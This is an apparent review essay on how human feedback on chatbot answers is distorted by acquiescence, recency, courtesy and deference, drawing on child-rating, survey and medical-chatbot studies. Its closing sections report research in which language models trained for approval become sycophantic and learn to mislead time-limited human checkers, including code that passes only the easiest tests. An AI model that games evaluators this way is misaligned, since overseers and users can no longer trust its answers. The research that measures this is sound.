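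Other researchers did not find a yes bias. Peterson and Biggs reported in 1997 that children aged two to five leaned towards "no" in interviews about an injury, particularly when they were unsure. In 1999, Brady and colleagues found no clear bias in children aged three to seven.

Mehrani and Peterson (2017), in *Interviewing Preschoolers*, suggest that some of the disagreement arises because young children follow the wording of the question. Earlier experimenters who found a yes bias had asked only positive questions ("Is it an apple?"), so they could not distinguish a child who followed the wording from one who always said "yes". Mehrani and Peterson asked each of 177 Iranian children 32 questions about eight household objects, and half of the questions were negative ("Is it not an apple?"). Persian suits this test because the two forms are equally simple and the language has a separate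 word for contradicting a negative question. The table gives the average number of correct answers out of eight.

| Wording of the question | Correct answer | Age 2 | Age 4 | Age 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | yes | 7.00 | 6.42 | 6.54 |
| Positive | no | 4.41 | 7.05 | 7.83 |
| Negative | yes | 1.20 | 4.68 | 5.94 |
| Negative | no | 7.60 | 7.71 | 7.83 |

Two-year-olds did well when a question's wording suggested the correct answer and badly when it didn't. Most would deny that an apple in front of them was an apple if the wording suggested that answer. By age six, the difference had almost disappeared. The children also said "no" somewhat too often overall, and the researchers have no firm explanation for that.

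In *Young children's activity involvement and responses to yes/no questions*, Behzadnia and Mehrani Rad found the same compliance when they asked 107 Persian preschoolers about a colouring activity. Iranian children may learn early to defer to adults, but Mehrani and Peterson doubt that culture fully explains the compliance, because it weakened as the children grew older in the same culture. If age is the main cause, preschoolers will often answer yes both to "Was that helpful?" and to "Was anything wrong?"

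### The last thing they heard

A choice between two things stops a child from saying "yes" to everything, but when the choice is spoken, toddlers tend to repeat whichever option came last. In *Cake or broccoli* (Sumner, DeAngelis and colleagues, 2019), 24 children aged about two answered questions about a toy bear, such as "Should Rori bring a lunchbox or a backpack to school?" Much later, the researchers asked the same question about another bear with the options reversed. When the children answered aloud, they chose the second option 85.2% of the time.

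A rough calculation shows how little preference is left in such answers. Suppose that on a fraction *f* of questions a child simply repeats the last option, and on the rest chooses what they like. Because each pair appears in both orders, a steady preference will fall on the second option half the time, so

f + (1 − f) / 2 = 0.852

which gives f ≈ 0.70. On this simple account, about 70% of the spoken choices carried no information about what the child wanted.

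When the children pointed instead of answering aloud, they chose the second option 51.6% of the time, about what chance would produce. But they pointed only after they had failed to answer aloud and the researcher had held up stickers of both options. Seeing the options may have helped them more than pointing did.

Sumner and colleagues also examined recorded conversations between parents and children, where the bias disappeared at around the age of three. It returned in a test with harder material, in which children aged three and four helped to name toys by choosing between invented names such as "Stog" and "Meeb". The longer the names were, the more often the children chose the second. The researchers suspect that young children can hold only the last option in memory, although scores on a separate memory test did not predict the bias. In *Children's recency tendency* (2017), Mehrani and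 Peterson found the same bias among 163 children aged two to five who spoke Persian, Kurdish or English.

Chatbot replies are much longer than "Stog" and "Meeb", so if a voice assistant read two aloud and asked a small child which was better, the child's answer might mostly reflect the order in which they were read. Playing each pair in both orders would reveal this effect, and showing pictures of the options might reduce it.

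### Five smiling faces

Researchers commonly use a row of faces to collect ratings from children who have outgrown these habits. The best-known version is the Smileyometer, which the computer scientist Janet Read and colleagues introduced in 2002 and based on children's drawings. It has five faces, from "Awful" to "Brilliant", and the child ticks one. The middle face smiles slightly because children took a straight mouth to mean boredom or irritation. Read recommends using the scale both before and after an activity, to compare how much fun the child expected with how much they had.

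Young children tend to choose ratings at the happy end of the scale. In the first studies, about 60% of children picked the top face both before and after. In 2006, Read and MacFarlane had 47 children aged 7 to 9 and 26 aged 12 to 13 rate a set of online games. More than 40% of the younger group gave every game the same score, compared with under 10% of the older group. Identical scores can't show which game is better. They also don't prove that the child couldn't tell the games apart, since the games might have been equally enjoyable.

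*Using the Smileyometer to measure UX with children* (Read and Horton, 2025) reviewed 87 papers that used the scale in some form. Most researchers asked for a single score at the end of an activity. High scores were common, and in one study 22 of 26 children aged three to five chose one of the top two faces. Some teams that hoped to find a difference between two activities found none, while others found one, for instance between museum visits with and without added technology.

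Read and Horton argue that much of the bunching occurs simply because adults rarely make children test unpleasant things. When some children disliked a robot in one trial, they did tick "Awful". One research team had children practise first by rating ice cream, broccoli and stubbing a toe, which gave them a reason to use the whole scale. The person or voice asking can also affect the ratings. In one experiment that the review cites, women's voices seemed to reduce the number of extreme positive ratings.

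Read helped to create the Smileyometer and so has a stake in its reputation, but the new data in the paper do show children telling things apart. The researchers had 135 children aged 8 to 11 play three of four tabletop games and rate each before and after. Watching the children, they thought the most popular was a plastic shark that snaps at players' fingers. The ratings agreed, with an average of 4.3 out of 5 for the shark and between 3.54 and 3.65 for the other three. Only 4 of the 135 children gave the top score every time. (This is a narrower test than the one in 2006, because a child who gave every game a 4 would pass it.)

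The order of play apparently affected the scores too. The card game Top Trumps averaged 3.95 among children who played it first and 3.33 among those who played it third, while the shark's score barely changed. The children may have compared each game with the ones before, or tired of card games. A child's score for a chatbot answer could likewise depend on earlier answers in the conversation.

Evidence from younger children is weaker. Read and Horton also collected 117 usable pairs of ratings from three- and four-year-olds in two British preschools, who were learning from tablet games, worksheets or slides. Both ratings were the top face, "Brilliant", in 14% of pairs in the first week and 40% in the fourth. Lower faces did appear, so the children weren't choosing the top one automatically. However, adults marked many of the sheets for them, and one researcher saw a child choose "not very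 good" for an activity the child was visibly enjoying. Another wasn't sure whether the children understood the scale or only the instruction to point to a face, so the variation in their scores could come from confusion as easily as from judgement.

### The sticker test

Hall, Hume and Tazzyman (2016), in *Five Degrees of Happiness*, describe a case in which face ratings barely showed a preference that almost every child shared. They were developing MIXER, a game that teaches children aged 9 to 11 to recognise and resolve cultural differences. Children advised Tom, a character at a summer camp, by dragging picture icons together on a tablet in one version and by picking sentences from a menu in the other.

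The 12 children in a pilot gave very high scores to whichever version they tried first, which left no room to score the second one higher if they liked it more. Their behaviour and conversation made it clear that they preferred the icons. The team redrew the rating scale's faces as colourful cartoons with stronger expressions. Another 29 children were then willing to use the middle face, but none chose a lower one.

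The team then ran the main comparison with 71 children in Germany. Half started with the icons and half with the menu, and after each version they answered eight questions using the redrawn faces. The icon version generally scored slightly better. On a scale from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), the worst average on any question was 2.61, for how exciting or dull the menu was. No child chose a face worse than the middle one on any question.

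At the end, each child received a gold star sticker to put on a picture of the version they liked best. Of the 60 stickers reported, 55 (92%) went on the icon version and 5 on the menu. The researchers don't account for the other 11 children, but even if all of them had chosen the menu, the icon version would have won by 55 to 16.

Most of the children had a preferred version of the game, but their ratings on eight questions with five faces each hardly showed it, partly because the ratings had little room to differ. The children were also in a very good mood before they began, probably because a new game was more fun than an ordinary lesson. A developer who had only the ratings might have concluded that the choice of version didn't matter.

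The stickers don't show how strongly the children felt. If all 55 liked the icons only slightly more, they would still have put their stickers there, and a small difference in ratings would have been accurate. In the Bradley–Terry model, a 92% choice rate puts the two versions about 2.4 points apart, but those points measure how consistently people choose, so a mild preference that everyone shares produces a large gap. The pilot suggests that the preference was more than slight, though nobody measured its strength. Some children may also have guessed that the adults were proudest of the icons. Hall and colleagues tried to prevent this by telling the children that the design was unfinished and that they wanted honest opinions.

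The stickers record which version the children liked, but MIXER was supposed to teach them something, and liking the icon version doesn't show that it was better for them. Children may or may not learn more from reading and choosing full sentences than from dragging pictures. A chatbot developer has the same problem with homework help, because a ten-year-old may prefer the reply that leaves the least to do.

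### Removing the unhappy faces

Hall and colleagues next tried to design a scale whose full range children would use. They kept changing the unhappiest face, and in these later rounds they also asked children to rate things like homework, hoping to get at least one bad score.

| Faces on the scale | Children | Lowest face that any child chose |
|---|---|---|
| Very happy to very unhappy | 12 | second |
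| The same range, redrawn as cartoons | 29, then 71 | third |
| Very happy to slightly unhappy | 23 | fourth |
| Very happy to neutral | 26 | fifth, but only for homework |
| Very happy to slightly happy | 29 | fifth, including for the game |

The children didn't give even homework an unhappy face. They used all five points of the scale only when every face was smiling. The team then used the all-smiling scale in the final evaluation of MIXER, where 132 children rated the game itself. Opinions of the characters' voices were divided, averaging 3.23 (5 was now the best score). Liking for the game averaged 4.20. Counting a faint smile as dislike, 8.3% of the children disliked it.

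The method's weak point is that someone has to decide that the least happy of five happy faces means "no", and a model trained on the raw clicks would not have that information. Read and Horton object that the new scale doesn't fix the original problem, because a child who starts with the top rating still can't rate anything later higher, and the scores still lean towards the happy end. The different groups of children also saw different scenes of an unfinished game, so the faces may not be the only reason for the change.

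More variation is useful only if it reflects differences in opinion, because random ticks would also cover the whole scale. Hall and colleagues could have checked this by repeating the two-version comparison with the new faces and seeing whether the scores now matched the stickers, but they don't report doing so.

*Beyond Likert ratings* (Burton et al.) tested whether children's answers were repeatable. Seventy-three children aged five and six judged how trustworthy 30 men looked in photographs, then repeated the task the next day. About half of the children rated each face from 1 to 5, with pictures of bigger and bigger cups to explain the numbers. The others saw five faces at a time and picked the most and the least trustworthy. Each face appeared in five sets. Its score was the number of times a child picked it as most trustworthy minus the number of times the child picked it as least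 trustworthy, so scores ranged from −5 to 5.

Children who picked from sets were significantly more consistent from one day to the next than those who gave ratings. Some of that advantage may come from having more data, since the children who picked saw each face five times and those who rated saw it once. But picking also spares a child from remembering what counted as a 4 ten faces ago. Asking young children to choose the best and worst of a few visible options seems a better way to learn what they like than asking for a score.

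The children could say quite consistently which men looked honest, but Burton and colleagues had no information about which men were honest. This limits what the improvement shows, because a rater can be consistent while responding only to appearances.

### Liking, understanding and accuracy

A thumbs-up from the ten-year-old at the well could reflect liking, understanding or accuracy, and each needs separate evidence. A choice between two answers can show which one a child of that age likes, as the stickers did. Even a rating scale can partly separate understanding from liking. In the final evaluation of MIXER, 11.4% of the children said that the game made little or no sense, a larger share than disliked it.

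Asking a child to use the information tests understanding more directly. Fritzley and colleagues asked children to copy each action, and a chatbot could ask the ten-year-old to explain its answer back. But a child can fully understand and clearly explain a false answer, such as the claim that boiling water for ten minutes removes nitrate.

To judge accuracy, a child needs knowledge of the subject or skill in telling reliable sources from unreliable ones. Children develop some of this skill early. Mercier and colleagues (2017) gave Japanese five-year-olds a strong argument, based on what someone had seen, and a circular one. The children tended to follow the strong argument, as Swiss and Maya children had in earlier studies. Matsui and colleagues (2016) found that even three- and four-year-olds notice how certain a speaker sounds and use it to decide whom to trust, although familiarity with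 the speaker also influenced them.

Judging by confidence is sensible with people, since someone who has looked in the cupboard usually sounds surer about what is in it than someone who hasn't. It works less well with the chatbot at the well, which gave its false answer as confidently as it would give a true one. The argument test offers little more protection, because a false explanation can be specific and not circular.

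Both experiments involved human speakers, so they don't show how children respond to a machine. A child might trust a chatbot less than a teacher, or might assume it knows everything. Several of the Smileyometer studies included robots, but a child's rating of how much fun it was to talk to a robot doesn't show whether the child noticed its mistakes.

To measure directly how well children can tell correct chatbot answers from incorrect ones, researchers could show them both kinds, equally friendly, confident and easy to read, and compare how often they approve of each. The result would probably depend on the topic as well as on age, since a ten-year-old may know more about a favourite game than adults do. Researchers would also have to allow for the differences in yes-saying that Soto and colleagues found among ten-year-olds. None of the experiments with faces, stickers and photographs included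 such a test or used the children's ratings to train a model. Their results support using children's choices as evidence of what children like, but not treating a child's thumbs-up as evidence that an answer is true.

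## Deference to the person or system being rated

Asking raters to choose between two answers prevents them from saying yes out of habit, but some still choose whichever answer the questioner seems to hope for. Psychologists call the cues that reveal this hope demand characteristics, a term that Martin Orne defined in 1959. These cues can be as plain as "I made this one" or as slight as a well-timed smile. Courtesy bias is a response to such cues in which people hold back criticism to avoid offending the person asking.

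Courtesy and acquiescence are easy to confuse because the polite answer is often "yes", but reversing the question separates them. If someone from the chatbot company asks the farmer "Was anything wrong with that answer?", an acquiescent farmer says yes and a courteous one says no. Using a balance of positive and negative questions therefore removes the effect of acquiescence from an average, but not the effect of courtesy. Some of the Nigerian patients who rejected negative statements about their clinic may only have been polite.

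In the model of a single rater, readiness to approve (*a*) cancels out of a comparison between answers A and B, which leaves

log-odds of choosing A = β(q_A − q_B) + c(x_A − x_B)

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, so zero means an even split and a positive number means a preference for A. If x is 1 for the answer the questioner favours and 0 for the other, then c is the effect of deference, and comparing the two answers does not remove it. c can also be negative, because some people resent the questioner and try to prove them wrong.

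### Two phones in Bangalore

Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2012), in *Yours is Better!*, measured this deference in 450 short interviews with men in Bangalore, India: 250 auto-rickshaw drivers hailed on a single street and 200 students at an elite graduate institute. The interviewer played the same 21-second music video on two identical smartphones and said that one used "my new player". She then asked which video looked better, or whether they looked the same, and why.

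Two women conducted the interviews. One was a white foreigner who had been in Bangalore for about a month and needed a translator to talk to the drivers. The other had grown up in the neighbourhood and spoke Kannada, the local language. Each woman interviewed 50 men from each group, and the order of the two phones was random.

| Raters | Interviewer | Chose her video | Chose the other | Saw no difference | Ratio |
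|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | Foreign, with translator | 35 | 7 | 8 | 5.0 |
| Drivers | Local | 19 | 9 | 22 | 2.1 |
| Students | Foreign | 25 | 11 | 14 | 2.3 |
| Students | Local | 24 | 14 | 12 | 1.7 |

Of the 144 men who stated a preference, 103 chose the interviewer's video over an identical one, a ratio of 2.5 to 1. Chance can't plausibly explain that total, though it could explain the differences between the four rows.

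In a second experiment, Dell and colleagues made one video visibly worse by cutting its resolution from 640 × 480 to 120 × 90 pixels and halving the frame rate. In some interviews nobody claimed either video, and in the others the interviewer claimed the worse one. They did not pair students with the local interviewer, because students had responded similarly to the two interviewers. The table leaves out the few men who saw no difference.

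| Raters | Who claimed the bad video | Chose bad | Chose good | Log-odds of choosing bad | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | Nobody | 4 | 38 | −2.25 | |
| Drivers | Local interviewer | 18 | 29 | −0.48 | 1.8 |
| Drivers | Foreign interviewer | 27 | 19 | 0.35 | 2.6 |
| Students | Nobody | 1 | 47 | −3.85 | |
| Students | Foreign interviewer | 10 | 38 | −1.34 | 2.5 |

A researcher who sent only the foreign interviewer would have concluded that the drivers liked the bad video, and one who sent only the local interviewer would have concluded the opposite.

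### A similar push from different starting points

The foreign interviewer's claim shifted the log-odds of choosing the bad video by almost the same amount in both groups, 2.6 for drivers and 2.5 for students. This suggests that the drivers were not much more deferential, although most of those with a preference switched to the bad video while most students held firm. The drivers' majority flipped mainly because their unprompted preference for the good video was weaker. If they had started at the students' log-odds of −3.85, a shift of 2.6 would have brought only about 22% of them to the bad video. The drivers mostly owned cheap phones and had little experience of sophisticated ones, which may be why they noticed the difference in quality less.

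The student figure is uncertain, however, because it depends on the one student who chose the bad video when nobody claimed it. If a second student had done the same, the shift would have been 1.8. A rough 95% interval runs from 0.4 to 4.6 for the students and from 1.4 to 3.8 for the drivers. The drivers may also have deferred more, since with identical videos the foreign interviewer's claim had an effect of 1.6 for drivers and 0.8 for students, but that gap could be due to chance. The safest conclusion is that a difference in discrimination is enough to explain the flip, and that the experiment was too small to show whether the groups also differed in deference. Chance could also have produced the 27 to 19 majority from an even split, but not the change from 4 to 38.

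In chatbot ratings, this makes deference most harmful where raters are least able to judge. Someone who knows that boiling leaves nitrate behind can resist a fairly strong hint that the company is proud of its answer. Someone who doesn't know this can't tell which answer is better, as with the two identical videos, so a modest hint is enough to decide the choice.

It is less clear whether the men believed what they said. Many gave detailed reasons. Although the two videos were identical, one student praised the better frame rate of the one he chose, and a driver found the colours of his choice richer and asked when the player would reach the market. Dell and colleagues conclude that these men believed what they were saying. But the interviewer had asked "Why?", so a man who chose her video out of politeness would also have needed a reason. One participant, after insisting on his honesty,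 added, "please don't be cross with me if it wasn't the right one". Either way, a fluent justification is poor evidence that a rater saw a real difference, so a developer can't screen out deference by asking raters to explain their choices.

### When the rater reads little

The drivers usually had some high-school education, so this was not a low-literacy sample. When people can't read well, their feedback depends more on helpers. A farmer who can't read the nitrate answer needs someone to read it aloud, perhaps translate it, explain what the thumb or the row of stars means, and often hold the phone. The rating could then reflect the farmer's opinion of the answer or of the helper's summary, or the helper's own opinion. It could also be a way to thank the helper.

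*Building Representative Corpora from Illiterate Communities* (Hirmer, Leonard and colleagues, 2021) describes several such distortions from years of fieldwork, mainly in sub-Saharan Africa. Translators can get a word like *omunyoro* wrong because it means "husband" to one Ugandan people and "member of the tribe" to a neighbouring one. Written transcripts lose tone and gesture, so a doubtful yes can read as a plain one. Speakers also adjust their answers to what they hope the visitors will bring, so a team that says it wants to build a school is likely to hear how much the community values education. Hirmer and colleagues class this as acquiescence, but it fits better under demand characteristics, since the same villagers would presumably stress lighting to a team that came about electricity.

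A voice chatbot could remove some of these intermediaries. *Improving Survey Participation in Low-Literacy Populations Through Value-Sensitive Conversational AI* (Maurya, 2026) compared six ways of asking 315 married women in rural northern India ten questions. Of the women, 38% had no formal schooling and another 44% had only primary education. The questions began with age and ended with contraception and who decides about having another child.

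| How the survey reached the women | Average share of questions answered |
|---|---|
| Volunteer reading from a paper form | 46% |
| Web form with optional audio | 51% |
| Voice on a web page | 68% |
| Automated phone call | 74% |
| Phone call with respectful greetings, slower speech and reminders that skipping was fine | 83% |
| The same with local dialect, a female voice and murmurs such as "hmm" | 89% |

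Maurya did not assign the methods at random, and only three or four volunteers ran each one, so an unusually good or bad volunteer could have changed a result. The study also measured whether women answered, without checking whether their answers were true. A voice that sounds like a kind relative might make a woman more candid or more anxious to please. The second possibility is a serious concern for chatbot ratings, because the chatbot may itself ask the user to rate it.

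People's praise when they first see a tool can also overstate how useful they find it. In *We Are Tired of Explaining* (2026), researchers showed 20 community health workers in rural India a chatbot for practising difficult conversations with patients. The workers reacted favourably, but the researchers warn that novelty and the wish to please may have contributed. Their caution is justified, because 19 of the 20 already knew of another chatbot that answers clinical questions over WhatsApp, and few of them actively used it.

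### User ratings beside expert scores

To measure how much deference inflates real feedback, researchers would need users and experts to judge the same answers. Recent field studies come close but seldom compare the two sets of judgements answer by answer.

*Development and Nationwide Multicentre Evaluation of Guideline-Grounded Large Language Model Chatbots* (Wilhelmi, Bartsch and colleagues, 2026) is one of the largest studies. It tested ten chatbots for people with rheumatic diseases in Germany over five months. The chatbots used OpenAI's older GPT-4o model and the national treatment guidelines. Users rated 2,671 of the 6,291 answers and liked 92.9% of those. Two rheumatologists scored 100 answers, and the team used their scores to guide a language model that judged the rest. The model classified 79.1% of answers as fully correct, 14.9% as partly correct and 6.0% as seriously wrong.

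Of the 190 dislikes, 125 were for answers with too little detail. The dislike rate (7.1% of ratings) is therefore not a measure of how often users caught seriously wrong answers, though it is close to the share of answers that were seriously wrong (6.0%). The published totals don't show how often users liked a wrong answer. In a separate questionnaire completed by 602 people, only 67.3% found the answers trustworthy, whereas 92.9% of ratings were likes. The comparison is loose because different people may have filled in the questionnaire, but it suggests that users can like an answer without trusting it.

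Smaller studies show similar gaps. In *Exploring ChatGPT effectiveness in addressing direct patient queries on colorectal cancer screening*, ten Italian patients found the answers trustworthy in every case, including the scenario where experts' average accuracy score was 3.7, compared with 4.3 in the best ones. In *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages*, satisfaction with AI replies was highest for questions about the heart, while information quality scores were highest for questions about hormones.

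None of these results proves deference. A patient who likes a partly correct answer may be unable to spot the fault, or may reasonably find the rest useful. But the setting seems to matter. In *Evaluating interactions of patients with large language models for medical information*, 292 people who had come for urological advice tried a chatbot and rated it well, then rated human urologists higher for understandable answers. In *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Model and Physician-Generated Responses*, 189 patients across Germany compared written answers about weight-loss surgery, and 64.9% preferred the AI's while 18.5% preferred the doctors'. The preference for AI was stronger among less educated patients. Courtesy towards the clinic could account for part of the difference between the studies, and the urology paper lists social desirability among its limitations. But the comparisons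 also differed, since the urology patients judged doctors from general experience and the surgery patients judged specific texts.

The gap between enthusiasm and evidence is wider among farmers. In 60 Decibels' *Smallholder farmers are following AI recommendations*, 99% of 450 Kenyan users of the advice chatbot FarmerChat called its recommendations trustworthy. 60 Decibels ran the survey with Digital Green, which makes the chatbot. Approval this high can hide differences in quality, as it did in the Nigerian clinics, and expert scores can have the same problem. In *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (2026), agronomists scored several language models and rated all of them very highly, with no statistically significant differences.

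### Deference to the machine

People may defer to a chatbot because they think it knows better, even though it can't take offence. Two of the Indian health workers expected others to do this, and proposed playing the chatbot's voice to relatives who resisted their advice.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested how attitudes to AI affect people who check its work. They showed 2,784 Americans ten tables from company reports, each with a figure for greenhouse gas emissions "according to the AI", and asked whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves and put errors in some. A week earlier, 1,230 of the participants had completed a survey on their attitudes to AI and automation. Those who viewed AI favourably accepted more of the wrong figures than sceptics did. Sceptics were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more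 correct figures. Attitude to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did.

The sceptics' advantage partly depends on the test. Of the seven tables that counted towards the score, four contained an error, so someone who rejected everything would have scored 57% and someone who accepted everything 43%. If the AI had made one mistake in fifty, habitual doubt would have lowered accuracy. Acquiescence may also contribute, because a person who agrees with everything could endorse favourable statements about AI in the survey and then say "correct" to every figure a week later. Beck and colleagues measured attitudes without trying to change them, so the result doesn't show that making people more sceptical would make them better checkers.

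Lack of motivation does not seem to have been the main problem. A bonus for the most accurate 10% made no real difference, and neither did seeing three wrong figures at the start. Participants caught 82% of misspelt numbers but only 31% of errors that required understanding the accounting rules. They flagged slightly fewer mistakes when they had to type in the right value for each one. A thumbs-down button that opens a form asking what went wrong would probably discourage some criticism in the same way.

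Experiments that change only the label give better evidence of cause. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work with a mark of 5 out of 10, randomly labelled as a colleague's or an AI's. A checklist showed which of the five answers were right, so teachers could easily work out that the fair mark was 8 in one version and 2 in the other. When the 5 was too harsh, teachers' own marks were 0.3 points (22%) further from the fair mark if the 5 was labelled as an AI's rather than a colleague's. When the 5 was too generous, the label made no detectable difference.

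So these teachers accepted strictness from AI rather than simply trusting it. Goulas and colleagues suggest that harshness is taken as a sign of competence, but this is a guess, because they asked teachers what they thought of the grader only after the grading. The effect appeared among younger, more educated and more technically confident teachers and was close to zero among the others, though the differences between groups were uncertain. It was also small compared with deference to any existing mark. Even when the label named a colleague, teachers stayed an average of 1.4 points away from the fair mark in the harsh version and 1.9 in the generous one.

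Wilson, Sim and colleagues found a larger effect in a hiring experiment in which 528 people picked candidates with help from a simulated AI that favoured some races. Without the AI's recommendations, people showed little bias. When the recommendations were severely biased, people followed them about 90% of the time, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025).

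People who defer to a system may then rate it highly. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified medical samples with the help of an AI that made systematic mistakes. Those who followed its bad advice more often, and so made more errors themselves, also tended to find it more helpful (correlation 0.43). A developer who trained on those ratings would have tended to reward the AI for misleading people.

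The word "new" can sway raters as well. Ma, Hiniker and Wobbrock (2026), in *Quantifying the Novelty Bias when Evaluating Interactive Prototypes*, had 48 people compare pairs of mice, keyboards, search engines and AI chatbots. The products in each pair worked identically and differed only in details such as colour and font, and in whether they were labelled "old" or "new". Up to 77% of people preferred the "new" version, depending on the product, and those who were enthusiastic about technology were no less susceptible. People also rated whichever chatbot they preferred up to 11.6% higher, so an arbitrary preference carried over into scores that look like separate evidence of quality.

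Participants may have assumed that newer products are better, or guessed that the researchers wanted the new one to win. Either way, if a developer's users know which of two chatbots is the latest release, some of its lead in the ratings comes from their knowing that it is new.

### Reducing deference

Hiding who made each item has the best evidence. In Bangalore, when nobody claimed either video, 38 of the 42 drivers with a preference chose the better one. A company can do the same in paid comparisons by removing model names and version labels. It can't hide its identity from people using its own app, but it can estimate how much a label matters by showing the same pair of answers to two random groups and including the label for only one. The difference in log-odds between the groups estimates c.

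Matching the interviewer to the respondent helps less. With the local interviewer, the effect on the drivers fell from 2.6 to 1.8, and 18 of them still chose the bad video. The comparison is also imperfect because the local interviewer had served as the foreigner's translator, so the foreigner's drivers faced two women instead of one. People aren't always more honest with an interviewer who is closer to them, and the right match depends on the subject. Dell and colleagues cite a study in Kenya in which people admitted lying to interviewers from outside the community, while Hirmer and colleagues cite one in Nepal in which people told male interviewers less about sex and contraception.

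Private voting should reduce polite ratings because nobody is there to please, but the evidence is indirect. Maurya's web form let women answer silently on their own phones, but they completed little more of it than of the paper interview. The form still required some reading, so people with little schooling may need to vote privately by voice or picture. Privacy also doesn't help when a rater's perception has changed, as Dell and colleagues believe happened in Bangalore, because someone who really sees richer colours on the favoured phone will vote for it in private too.

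Another remedy is to ask people what they did with an answer. 60 Decibels reminded the Kenyan farmers of their last three questions to FarmerChat and asked what they had done as a result. The interviewers couldn't see the chatbot's replies, so they couldn't steer farmers towards the advice. About 66% reported an action, and in 80% of those cases it at least partly matched what the chatbot had recommended. By this measure, roughly half of the farmers acted on the advice, which is far more informative than 99% calling it trustworthy.

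A farmer who acts on a chatbot's advice has taken it seriously, but someone with expertise still has to check whether it was right. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* (2026) describes reviewers who score chatbot answers for accuracy, safety and local relevance, and correct them with details such as planting calendars for the Indian state of Bihar. If reviewers scored the answers that farmers had acted on, a developer could see how often farmers followed bad advice and how they had rated it.

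## Raters who try to judge and cannot

Hiding the maker's name removes one reason to favour an answer, but it doesn't help the rater see which answer is right. The Bangalore drivers chose well when nobody claimed either video as their own, because anyone can see that a picture is blurred. But a false statement about nitrate looks just like a true one, so a weak rater may read it twice, want to be fair, and still approve it.

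### What effort cannot supply

The ten-year-old at the well doesn't know enough chemistry to judge the answer. The accountant may know enough to work out that boiling concentrates nitrate, but not in the few minutes before her meeting. On other questions, users can't see the evidence they need. If a chatbot says it consulted three government websites, the user can't see whether it did. Users usually learn how advice turned out long after they rated it, if at all. The farmer might hear about the nitrate from a laboratory or a doctor, but the thumbs-up would still be in the company's log.

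*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) includes a small check of how users handle errors. In a sample of 50, the researchers found 12 responses that made factual claims, and 9 of those contained at least one mistake. Most of the mistakes were plausible, such as a number slightly off or an invented book title under a real author's name. One response understated how often pregnancy kills women in the United States. In two cases the user picked the option with the most mistakes. One user, an expert in Italian comics, kept testing the model until it made something up, and caught the error. Twelve responses are too few to estimate a rate, but they illustrate that discrimination, the β in the model of a single rater, depends on the subject as well as the person.

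Someone who can't check an answer directly can still guess from its appearance, and this is often sensible. Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of the correct explanations people write cite a source and 30% of the wrong ones do. A citation then doubles the odds that an explanation is correct. A reader who gives it that weight is reasoning well and has a c of ln 2, or about 0.69, for citations. Now suppose a chatbot cites sources in 90% of its answers, whether they are right or wrong. Its citations are no evidence of correctness, but a reader who gives them the same weight as before would still move from 50% to 67% confidence each time.

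Length, fluency and a confident tone can also mislead raters, because people who write this way often know their subject. Even agreement with the rater's opinion is some evidence of accuracy if the rater is right more often than not.

### Replies that agree with the user

Early evidence that this last cue had entered training data came from Anthropic. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, took 15,000 pairs of replies from the company's collection of human choices. They had OpenAI's GPT-4 compare the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's views. They then estimated how much each feature mattered:

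P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Here φ is 1 if reply A has more of a feature, −1 if reply B does and 0 if they don't differ. α is that feature's weight. The formula is the Bradley–Terry model with a list of features in place of a single score.

It predicted 71.3% of the choices the researchers had held back, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. With everything else equal, a single feature changed the chance that people would choose a reply by at most about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the strongest predictors, though not always the strongest. Truthfulness also made people more likely to choose a reply.

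Agreement therefore has a real but modest effect, and some of it may be harmless. The agreement feature combined beliefs with preferences, so a reply could score well by respecting a request for a vegan recipe. GPT-4 also labeled which replies were truthful, and its mistakes would make the comparison less reliable.

In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. Crowd-workers, who couldn't look anything up, then chose between a reply that corrected the user, with an explanation, and a reply that agreed. The agreeing replies were unusually persuasive because each was the one scored highest by a reward model out of 4,096 attempts.

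The raters usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for the harder misconceptions, which were those that Claude 2 gave a higher probability of being true. None of the raters was the user in the prompt, so they had no stake in that user being right, and those who preferred the false answer were apparently persuaded by a good argument for it.

The reward model behind Claude 2, which was trained partly on human choices, had a similar weakness. For the hardest misconceptions, it scored the reply that agreed with the misconception above an explained correction 45% of the time. When the correction came without an explanation, it scored the agreeing reply higher in 95% of all cases. This suggests that a correct answer can score lower because it is brief.

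### Three minutes to find the mistake

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether people can still catch a model's errors after it has been trained for approval. They hired 35 experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, to check answers about long passages. In each answer, the model chose one of two options and argued for it, and the reader had three minutes to decide which option was right. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to check a program and could run it on their own test cases. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. They judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which.

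The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare two anonymous chatbots. The other learned from the judgments of people who had evaluated similar arguments without a time limit. Programs only had to pass the two easiest tests to earn the reward, because the students in a pilot had each relied on two or three simple tests.

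| Task and source of the reward | Verdicts that were wrong, before → after RLHF | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before → after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, untimed judgements | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points across the three versions, while the share of correct outputs barely changed. When the untimed judgements were used as the reward, readers were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than guessing at random between the two options.

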